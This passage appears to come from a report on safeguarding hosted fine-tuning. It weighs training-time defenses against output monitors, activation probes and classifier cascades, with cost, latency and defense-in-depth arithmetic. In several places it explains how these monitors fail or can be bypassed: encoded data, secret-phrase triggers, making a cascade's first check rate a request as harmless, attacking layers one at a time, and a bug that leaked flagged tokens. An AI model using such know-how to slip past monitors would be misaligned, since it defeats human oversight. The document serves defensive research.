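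A provider with thousands of customer models could start by testing the probes most likely to have failed. Duan built a predictor that ranks probes by their expected loss in AUROC, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When Duan left out one kind of update at a time, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of about 0.72. This is accurate enough to decide which probes to test first, but the others still need testing.

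Even a full recheck can only test a probe on prompts that the provider knows how to write, so the probe may pass on plain requests and still fail on requests that use a private code or a secret phrase. Training one probe across many fine-tuned models, as Youstra and colleagues did for CIFR, may make it less sensitive to any one customer's changes.

With LoRA, the provider could also detach the customer's add-on, run the same text through the original model and apply the probe to that model's internal states. The customer's training could then no longer make the probe outdated, but each request would need a second pass through a model. The probe would also lose its advantage over a text classifier on encoded requests.

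## Cost and latency

A probe costs almost nothing to run, but rechecking it for every customer's model adds expense. To compare keeping models safe in training with monitoring their outputs, a provider has to count the one-time cost of building each defense, the cost of applying it to each fine-tuning job, the cost of running it on each token, and the losses when it blocks harmless work or leaves a customer with a weaker model.

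### Which policy bears which cost

| Cost | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Building the defense | Hardening each base model and choosing the defense's settings | Creating training examples, training the monitor and paying people to attack it |
| Each job | Longer training or a repair, then tests of the result | Almost nothing for a text classifier, a recheck for a probe |
| Each token | Usually nothing | The monitor's computation |
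| Lost value | Worse results on the customer's task, refusals of harmless requests | Blocked harmless requests and replies |

Pre-release checks add a cost per job under either policy.

Building a monitor takes a lot of human work, including many hours of attacking it. For the system Anthropic presented in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards of up to $35,000 for successful attacks.

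Safer training can also have drawbacks other than the cost of computing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues argued in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that building safety into the served model could harm its performance, make it harder to patch and complicate its training. They were developing monitors and did not measure these effects.

### The break-even volume

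Let F be the cost per job of a defense, c the cost of serving one token, and r the monitor's cost as a share of c. After N tokens, the monitor has cost N·r·c. This equals F when

N = F/(r·c).

Suppose F is $1, about the price of the cheapest useful audit by Egler and colleagues, and serving a million tokens costs $10. A monitor with 1% overhead costs $0.10 per million tokens, so its cost reaches $1 after 10 million tokens. With the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first practical system, the cost reaches $1 after about 420,000 tokens. If one of the insurer's letters and its reply total 850 tokens, these volumes are about 11,800 and 500 letters.

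A training-time defense usually costs more than $1. If it adds 17.5% to the cost of a $120 job, F is $21.

| Monitor's share of inference cost | Break-even volume for F = $1 | Break-even volume for F = $21 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10 million tokens | 210 million tokens |
| 5% | 2 million | 42 million |
| 23.7% | 0.42 million | 8.9 million |
| 100% | 0.1 million | 2.1 million |

The 1% row is close to Anthropic's estimate for its January 2026 system if it guarded Claude Opus 4. The 5% row is also realistic. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that classifiers for biological weapons make up close to 5% of total inference costs for some of the company's models. He worries that competitors could save money by removing theirs. The last row is for a monitor as expensive as the served model, such as a second pass through the original model to keep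 a probe accurate.

The percentage that a classifier adds to cost, r, depends on the model's price. A classifier that costs $0.10 per million tokens adds 1% to the cost of a model priced at $10 per million and 10% to that of a model priced at $1. The break-even volume is 10 million tokens in both cases, but a provider that kept r at 1% for the cheaper model would wrongly get 100 million.

A few heavy users can determine which policy is cheaper overall. Suppose that 900 customers each use 1 million tokens and 100 customers each use 1 billion. At 1% overhead, monitoring costs $0.10 for each small customer and $100 for each large one, or $10,090 in total. A $1 check on each customer's fine-tuning job costs $1,000 in total, even though monitoring is cheaper for the 900 small customers.

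The formula leaves out building costs. If policy A costs $50,000 more to build and the provider runs 10,000 jobs, the provider should add the difference, $5 per job, to F.

### Equal cost does not mean equal protection

At 10 million tokens, the $1 audit and the 1% monitor cost the same but protect against different things. The audit caught about 20% of malicious jobs at a 1% false-positive rate and missed the rest. When it catches a job, the provider can prevent all of that model's harmful answers before it goes into service.

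A monitor that blocks 90% of plainly harmful replies would do so for every model, including those whose customers removed the refusals by accident. But it might block none of the replies written in a private code. A provider worried mainly about customers accidentally making models less safe would therefore benefit more from the monitor, while one worried about private codes might prefer the audit. The break-even volume can't settle this choice because it doesn't measure how much harm each one prevents.

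### Reusing the model's own computation

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) looked for monitors that reuse computation the served model has already done. One was a linear probe on the model's internal states. Another was a copy of the model's final layer, retrained to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The earlier layers run only once, and the customer still gets answers from the original final layer.

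They trained these monitors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of several sizes. Each cost below is a share of the cost of running the served model. The costs for the retrained layer and the first and last probes are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

| Monitor | Approximate cost | Detection performance |
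|---|---:|---|
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |
| Probe using a moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| Probe averaging the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

The moving-average probe scores each token and updates

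average = 0.5 × (new score) + 0.5 × (previous average).

The probe then uses the highest value its moving average reached. If 98 tokens in a prompt score 0.1 and two neighboring tokens in the middle score 0.9, the average over the whole prompt is only 0.116, but the moving average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.7. The probe can therefore detect a short harmful passage in a long document with almost no extra computation.

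The researchers measured detection at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which is more useful to a provider than an ordinary AUROC. But their prompts came from human attackers who were trying to beat other defenses. Nobody attacked these monitors directly, so the savings might come with a loss of protection that the test could not show.

### Sending only doubtful cases to the expensive check

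A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on cases that the cheap check finds suspicious. If the checks cost C₁ and C₂ and a share f of harmless traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

C₁ + f·C₂.

Many false positives are acceptable in the first check because it doesn't block anything itself. When it wrongly flags one of the insurer's letters, the provider pays for a second check, and the insurer may never notice.

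Cunningham and colleagues built Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) in stages. They first replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and reply together. It uses 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

They then added a first classifier that checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the second. It costs about a third as much per exchange as the second. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the two together cost an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so most of the remaining savings had to come from a cheaper first check.

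The final system uses a probe as the first classifier. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each layer's state, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so the cascade uses about 0.055 units of compute, an eighth as much as before.

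| System | Cost compared with the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier monitor's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. The last system's refusal rate comes from a trial in which the system ran on live traffic without blocking anything.

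When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two scores before it decides:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 0.65, which corresponds to a 66% probability of harm. In tests on recorded attacks, the combination did better than either monitor alone, partly because a probe and a text classifier make less similar mistakes than two text classifiers do.

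The results show a large drop in cost with no clear loss of protection, but they don't show that the final, cheapest system is the safest. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on it. If they found serious weaknesses at the same underlying rate as in the cascade of two classifiers, they would still find one or none in that many attempts about 48% of the time. At the rate for the original pair of classifiers, the chance would be about 12%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

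A cascade also gives attackers a new target. If they can get the first check to rate a request as harmless with high confidence, the request never reaches the better classifier.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues (January 2026) compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The first column of results is a weighted average of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

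| Monitor | Weighted error | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories that it missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 41.8% |

The probe nearly matched the larger models on weighted error but missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash. A provider that compared only cost and average error would not notice this weakness.

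Google's cascade accepts the probe's decision when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the cases in between to a language model, Flash. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, it allows a request that scores 0.05, blocks one that scores 0.95 and sends one that scores 0.6 to Flash. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges were wide, though, so the cascade may not be more accurate.

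A better design can also reduce the cost of building a probe. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much and gave a weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe, which was trained only on short prompts. The selected probe missed 3% of attacks hidden in long prompts, while a simple probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99%.

### The missing price of rechecking

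The two Anthropic studies and the Google study estimate the cost of monitors for a company's own models, but not the cost of rechecking a probe for thousands of models that customers have fine-tuned.

Suppose that a recheck uses 2,000 test prompts of 300 tokens each. At $10 per million tokens, it costs $6 per model. If G is this cost, the break-even volume becomes

N = (F − G)/(r·c).

A $21 training-time defense and a 1% monitor cost the same at 210 million tokens if the monitor has no fixed cost, and at 150 million tokens when its fixed cost is included. The $1 audit costs less than the monitor's fixed cost alone, so the monitor is more expensive than the audit at any volume. A text classifier avoids most of that fixed cost.

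Human work could cost more than the computation. If someone spends 50 minutes reading examples of each customer's text, the reading for 5,000 models would take about 4,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. The provider could share one set of examples among similar customers, but it might miss false alarms that affect only one of them.

A stale probe can also make a cascade more expensive. If fine-tuning raised the share of traffic passed to the second classifier from 5.5% to 15%, a 1% overhead would become about 2.7%. The provider would at least see the increase on its computing bill. If the probe instead became less sensitive, the bill would fall while more harmful requests got through.

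### What blocked and misplaced letters cost

Computation may be a small part of the total. Suppose that a clerk spends five minutes on each letter the monitor wrongly blocks, at $30 an hour. Each mistake costs $2.50. Over 10 million tokens, or about 11,800 letters, the costs would be:

| Monitor | Computation | Letters blocked | Clerk's time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% overhead, 0.05% wrongly blocked | $1 | 6 | $15 |
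| 23.7% overhead, 0.38% wrongly blocked | $24 | 45 | $112 |

With either monitor, the insurer spends more on the clerk's time than the provider spends on computation. The block rates come from general traffic on Claude, so the insurer's rates could be higher or lower.

The same applies to policy A. If a training-time defense made the model 2 percentage points less accurate, the model would misplace about 235 more letters, at a cost of nearly $590. A misplaced letter could also cost more than a blocked one, because nobody may notice the mistake. But Antibody improved accuracy on a similar sorting task, so in some cases a defense could save money by reducing errors.

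The provider's choice of threshold partly determines these losses. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, the selected type of probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. A provider that pays only for computation and lost customers has a reason to prefer the less sensitive setting, because the missed attacks may harm other people instead.

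### How checks delay a reply

Chat service customers notice how long the first word takes to appear. Refusals that survive fine-tuning add no delay. How much delay a monitor adds depends on when it runs.

An input check can run while the model starts on its answer. If the check takes 0.2 seconds and the model needs 0.5 seconds to produce its first token, the check adds no delay for the user. The provider wastes a little computation when it blocks a request the model has already begun to answer. In a cascade, a doubtful request may have to wait for the second check. This barely changes the average delay, but it could repeatedly slow responses for the same few customers, such as an insurer whose letters often mention arson.

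Checking a reply as it streams adds almost no delay, and the check can stop the reply midway. A probe can score each token as it is generated, while a separate classifier runs at least one step behind. Both have to score the reply before it is complete, and the opening of a harmful reply may contain nothing harmful.

Constitutional Classifiers++ trains its probe with a loss that lets it score the innocent opening of a harmful reply as harmless without much penalty. The loss gives each position in the reply a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's smoothed score there. If the opening has z = −3 and a later harmful passage has z = 2, the opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the passage gets 99.3%. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply gets a large weight, so training discourages it.

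The provider can also hold back the whole reply until the check is complete. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes 10 seconds to write, so the first word appears about 10 seconds late. A compromise is to hold back only the latest tokens. Suppose that harmful details begin after token 200 and the monitor detects them at token 230:

| Tokens held back | Added delay before the first word | Tokens the user receives | Harmful tokens among them |
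|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 seconds | 230 | 30 |
| 25 | 0.5 seconds | 205 | 5 |
| 50 | 1 second | 180 | 0 |
| Whole reply | 10 seconds | 0 | 0 |

These figures leave out the time the check takes. A one-second buffer works as well as a ten-second one here because the monitor detects the harm within 50 tokens. The one-second buffer would be too short if the monitor needed 100 tokens.

The software that stops a flagged reply also has to work. During the test of Anthropic's first prototype, Sharma and colleagues found a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. At 50 tokens a second, that is up to about 2.6 seconds of text.

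Some customers can accept a full check more easily than others. The insurer's model returns a category and a short reason, perhaps 30 tokens, so holding back the reply adds only 0.6 seconds. A letter in an overnight batch can wait longer. An agent's command to a payment system has to be complete before it can run anyway, but if the agent sends 20 commands in a row and each check takes 0.3 seconds, the checks add 6 seconds.

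A provider can limit the longer delay to users it already suspects. OpenAI describes this for GPT-5 and later models, as a mild first response to a possible violation of its rules. It holds the reply during the extra checks, then starts streaming if the reply passes or sends the user no tokens if it fails. OpenAI suggests that customers show a loading symbol during the wait.

To delay only the suspicious person, OpenAI needs to know which requests come from which user. It asks its business customers to attach a stable, anonymous ID for each of their users. The insurer could do this for its staff and claimants, so that one person's behavior would be less likely to slow the service for everyone else. A malicious customer could assign a new ID to every request, so the provider also needs to track the account as a whole. The delay may also help an attacker, who could time the first word of each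 reply to learn which requests seem suspicious.

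## Combining the layers, and the option of not offering fine-tuning

A provider can combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together in one of every ten billion cases. If all ten fail in the same cases, the set still fails 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

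The nuclear industry relies on layered defenses more than any other industry. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), it requires the layers to be independent so that "common cause failures" cannot defeat several at once. One such failure would be a flood that disables both a pump and its backup.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Let a be the share of harmful cases that one layer misses and b the share that another misses. The share that both miss is

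ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. The term after ab is the covariance. It is zero when the misses are independent and positive when the layers tend to miss the same cases. The total never exceeds the smaller of a and b, because a case that gets past both layers must get past the better one.

An audit that misses 44% of malicious fine-tuning jobs, about the rate that Egler and colleagues measured, would miss 440 out of 1,000. A monitor that fails to stop 20% of the same 1,000 jobs once the models are in use would miss 200.

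| Overlap between the misses | Correlation | Jobs that both miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −0.44 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 88 |
| Partial | 0.30 | 148 |
| Complete | 0.56 | 200 |

Together, the monitor and the audit miss 8.8% of jobs if their misses are independent and up to 20% if they are not. At 20%, the audit misses every job that the monitor misses, so it adds nothing. Even then, the correlation between their misses is only 0.56, because the audit also misses 240 jobs that the monitor catches.

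Adding a weak layer can therefore help more than adding a strong one. If the provider replaces the audit with a text classifier that misses only 15% of the jobs, but the monitor misses all of those too, 15% still get through. The monitor and a far less accurate but independent audit together let through 8.8%. For this reason, Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favor techniques that fail in different cases, even if those techniques fail more often.

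When a provider blocks whatever any layer flags, the layers' false alarm rates roughly add. If one layer flags 1% of harmless cases and another flags 2%, the provider blocks 2.98% of harmless cases if the errors are independent, and between 2% and 3% depending on how much they overlap. Overlapping errors make detection worse, but they also mean that fewer honest customers are blocked.

The provider could instead block a case only when both layers flag it. If the layers' errors are independent, those false alarms would fall to 0.02%. But a malicious job would escape if either the audit or the monitor missed it, so 55.2% of malicious jobs would get through (1 − 0.56 × 0.80).

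### How much real safeguards overlap

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says, "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." Two other 2026 studies tried to measure that worth, but neither used models that customers had fine-tuned.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. A good check would block 560 of them. Some of the checks were language models acting as judges, and one was a fixed list of 174 text patterns.

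| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The judges missed many of the same actions, and choosing judges from different companies helped little. The patterns and the judges failed on different actions, possibly because the patterns match characters while the judges interpret meaning. Yang did not prove that the patterns and the judges are independent, and nobody was trying to evade them.

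The patterns also worked well only on the kinds of action they covered. On a set of mostly cloud-computing actions, they missed 52.9% of those they should have blocked. Adding patterns for cloud services cut the list's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A provider that tested the list alone could have wrongly concluded that the update made the list and panel together safer.

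Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did include an attacker. They protected Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with seven safeguards, including a safety classifier, two activation probes and a system prompt that encourages refusals. Software then searched for prompts that would get each of 100 harmful requests past the safeguards.

| Defense | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
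|---|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Safety classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |
| Best of the other six alone | 65% | 20% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |

Adding six safeguards to the classifier made no measurable difference to the attacker and more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts. These prompts resembled the harmful ones, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to refusals in ordinary traffic. Without the classifier, the six safeguards together did somewhat better than the best of them alone, but they did not hold the attacker to 47%, as separate attacks on each had suggested they would.

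The safeguards also interfered with one another. The full set refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that no single safeguard refused. Two of the seven change the prompt or the instructions that the model receives, which changes what the others evaluate. A fine-tuning provider faces a similar problem when extra refusal training shifts an activation probe's scores. The provider has to test the complete system, because testing the parts separately can overstate the system's protection and understate its false alarms.

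Even the classifier's good result depended on the type of attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a method in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, 19% of the harmful requests got past the classifier, and the new method used only about a thirtieth of the search budget.

Layers can fail on the same cases even when they share no parts, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked independently from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

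A mixture of easy and hard cases is enough to produce this effect. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful requests are in plain language and 100 are in a private code. Two classifiers each miss all of the coded requests and, independently of each other, 10% of the plain ones. Each misses 190 requests, or 19%. Together they let through 109 requests, 9 plain and 100 coded, whereas multiplying 19% by 19% would give an estimate of about 36.

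Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that, among the safeguards other than the classifier, differences in difficulty explain 71% of the association on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2. A provider should therefore measure how often safeguards miss the same attacks, separately for each kind of attack.

### Causes that defeat several layers at once

Fine-tuning creates common causes of its own, because one training file can affect nearly every later safeguard.

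| Cause | Layers that can fail together | Layers with a better chance |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded training data and replies | Data screens, tests in plain language, training-time defenses that look for harmful examples, text classifiers | Probes trained across many fine-tuned models, limits on the format of replies, checks on the customer |
| Harmful behavior tied to a condition | Tests of the finished model, repairs to the weights, rechecks of a probe | Constraints during training, output classifiers if the reply is in plain text |
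| Changed internal states | The model's refusals, activation probes | Separate text classifiers, probes on the original model |
| Harm missing from the provider's list | Data screens, model tests and classifiers built from that list | Human approval of important actions |

When the data is encoded, all the layers in the second column fail because they can't decode it, and another text classifier would probably fail too. Limiting the format of replies still works because it doesn't require decoding the text.

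A hidden condition can defeat the model test, the repair and the recheck of the probe together, because all three depend on which prompts the provider chooses. An output classifier doesn't depend on those prompts, because it reads the real conversation.

Changes to a model's internal states are a particular risk for a provider that relies on both refusals and a probe, because one fine-tuning job can weaken both. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier make less similar mistakes than two text classifiers do, but they tested this on models that no customer had fine-tuned.

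The problem in the last row can affect even a provider whose checks use different technology. Microsoft checks both the training file and the finished model for the same four kinds of harm, so both checks can work perfectly and still let through a model that gives reckless financial advice.

### What the layers add for a careless customer

Suppose that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the insurer's model answering 45% of harmful requests, close to what Guo and colleagues found for Llama after 5,000 everyday examples. A monitor misses 10% of harmful cases, and a training-time defense would cut the 45% to 5%. If the model's failures and the monitor's are independent, the shares of harmful requests that get a harmful answer are:

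| | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 45% | 4.5% |
| Training-time defense | 5% | 0.5% |

Whichever safeguard the provider adds first removes most of the harm. The monitor removes 40.5 percentage points on its own but only 4.5 when added after the defense, and the defense removes 40 on its own but only 4 when added after the monitor. A provider that already has a good monitor could reasonably decide that 4 points don't justify slower training and a possible loss of accuracy, but those 4 points are eight-ninths of the harm that remains after the monitor.

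Assuming that the model's refusals and the monitor fail independently probably overstates how much protection they give together. Karne found that monitors catch a larger share of the requests a model refuses than of those it answers, so the two protections overlap. Of the indirectly worded requests, Gemma answered 53% and the best monitor missed 41%. If these failures were independent, about 22% of the requests would get past both. If that monitor were 1.5 times as likely to catch a request that Gemma refuses as one it answers, the figure would be about 28%.

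The layers also cover different harms, since a model that still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning can block some that a weapons classifier would not flag. The monitor helps most where the training-time defense performed poorly, as Antibody did on general instructions.

A simple experiment would settle how much a training defense and an output monitor each add. A researcher would fine-tune a model with and without the defense, apply the same monitor to both versions, and count the harmful answers that reach the user. Neither the work by Sharma and colleagues nor the studies of Antibody and adaptive regularization included this comparison.

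### What they add against a malicious customer

Average miss rates are a poor guide when the customer chooses the attack. Suppose a provider has a training-time defense and an output classifier, and each misses 10% of attacks that use a secret phrase and plain text. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1% of those attacks. For attacks that use a private code, the training-time defense misses 95% and the classifier misses all of them, so together they miss 95%. An attacker who can use a private code will do so, so reducing the 1% to 0.1% helps only against attackers who can't.

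Using both policies still protects better than using either alone against a malicious customer who writes in plain text. Adaptive regularization sharply reduced harmful answers after a secret phrase in four of five models, and an output classifier might stop the rest. The customer would also have to encode the replies to evade the classifier.

When a customer uses a private code, a training-time defense that relies on reading the data adds little to a text monitor. A provider that already has a text monitor would do better to add a probe trained across many fine-tuned models or an agent that investigates the training file. A provider with only training-time defenses would also gain more from either of these than from an ordinary output classifier.

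A malicious customer can also attack the layers one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a set of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. Hosted fine-tuning makes this easier in one respect, because the data screen, the model test and the monitor act at different times and the customer can get past one before facing the next.

### Checking the customer instead of the model

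Identity checks, restricted access and account bans don't require the provider to understand the training data, so they can fail for different reasons than the technical layers do.

OpenAI describes a gradual process for banning organizations from GPT-5. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the organization a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to GPT-5. The delay gives an honest organization time to find the person responsible. OpenAI can also block a single user's anonymous ID, but it says it cannot currently reverse such a block, which is a serious drawback if the user was flagged by mistake. The organization also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts in its application.

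That process doesn't show how OpenAI treats fine-tuned models, because customers cannot fine-tune GPT-5 there. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it promised to combine continuous automated safety tests of the tuned models with monitoring of their use (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024).

A ban makes an imperfect audit more useful, because a customer who loses their account after one rejection can't keep trying to get past the audit. But the provider can't ban people based on the audit alone, since only 5% of the alarms were correct in the earlier example with 10 malicious jobs in 10,000.

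Vetting further reduces the share of alarms that are correct. If it keeps out nine of the ten malicious customers, the audit still flags about 100 harmless jobs and has a 56% chance of catching the one malicious customer who remains, so fewer than 1% of alarms are correct. The service is safer, but reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may become careless.

A provider can also limit which models customers may tune. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, in a version from August 2026, lists only the GPT-4.1 family, one version of GPT-4o and o4-mini as tunable. Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in May 2026 but limited it to "gated" access. Neither page gives safety as the reason for the limit, but an older model that loses its refusals usually has less knowledge that would be dangerous to reveal. An older model may also sort claims letters well enough, though the limit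 is a greater disadvantage for customers with harder tasks.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is going further by ending self-serve fine-tuning. It publishes the timeline, and its *Deprecations* also gives the October date for some older models.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never run a fine-tuning job can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
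| October 23, 2026 | Retirement date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini retire, along with their fine-tuned versions |

A fine-tuned model stops being available when its base model is retired. If the insurer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in the first days of January, it would have less than two weeks to use the new model. The October and January retirements cover every model on OpenAI's August list, though the company says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running.

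OpenAI told developers by email that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning because it sees fewer uses that need it. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company as saying that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster." Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for working with models without retraining them. On OpenAI's forum, a customer speculates in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the company wants to save money.

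The passage that Sawers quotes doesn't mention safety, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that OpenAI found its checks on fine-tuned models inadequate. The withdrawal still affects safety. If the insurer goes back to giving instructions and examples in each request, it uses a model whose refusals no customer has altered. A probe fitted to that model doesn't need to be refitted for each customer. A malicious user can still explain a private code in a prompt, but the explanation passes through the provider's monitors every time.

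Without fine-tuning, honest customers lose the benefits listed in OpenAI's guide: using more examples than fit in one request, writing shorter prompts and training a smaller, cheaper model for a single task. If the insurer had to include 50 sample letters of 300 tokens each in every request, that would add 15,000 tokens. At the earlier price of $10 per million tokens, sorting each letter would cost about 16 cents instead of less than 1 cent, before any discount for repeated text. Most of the extra cost disappears if a newer model needs only a paragraph of instructions, as OpenAI suggests.

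### What other providers offer

Customers who still want fine-tuning can go elsewhere, and the checks they meet there vary.

Microsoft offers the widest documented choice of models to fine-tune. It offers GPT-5 to selected customers, and it also offers o4-mini. Microsoft (2026) added o4-mini training in more than 13 regions in April. It also lists open models, including Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3B. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, newcomers had until March 31, 2026, to become fine-tuning customers. Microsoft planned to keep GPT-4o training available until at least the end of September 2026 and to serve the resulting models until March 31, 2027, about two and a half months after OpenAI retires its own.

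The data scan, model test and content filtering that Microsoft documents cover both training and use. When a customer pauses a job, the partly trained model also has to pass a safety evaluation before anyone can deploy it. Microsoft lets customers copy a trained model to another region or subscription within the same organization, then train and deploy the copy separately. If Microsoft applied a stricter monitor to the original, it would have to apply it to the copy too.

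Google Cloud offers supervised tuning of Gemini models and preference tuning, which trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional automatic evaluation, still in preview, that runs after a tuning job. A malicious customer could leave it off, so it can't replace a test that the provider requires. Google may run other checks.

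Google has not always offered fine-tuning for its newest models. In a forum post titled *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro says that the model is due to shut down on June 17, 2026, and that no Gemini 3 model can be tuned yet. Google may have added Gemini 3 tuning since then, but the example shows that a product schedule can restrict fine-tuning as effectively as a safety rule.

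Amazon's Bedrock service still offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude in May 2026, according to Sawers, who does not describe the safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup, launched a service for fine-tuning open models in October 2025. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several sizes of Gemma 4 for fine-tuning. Anyone can also train open models privately, so a provider's checks on fine-tuning these models mainly protect honest customers and the people who use those customers' applications.
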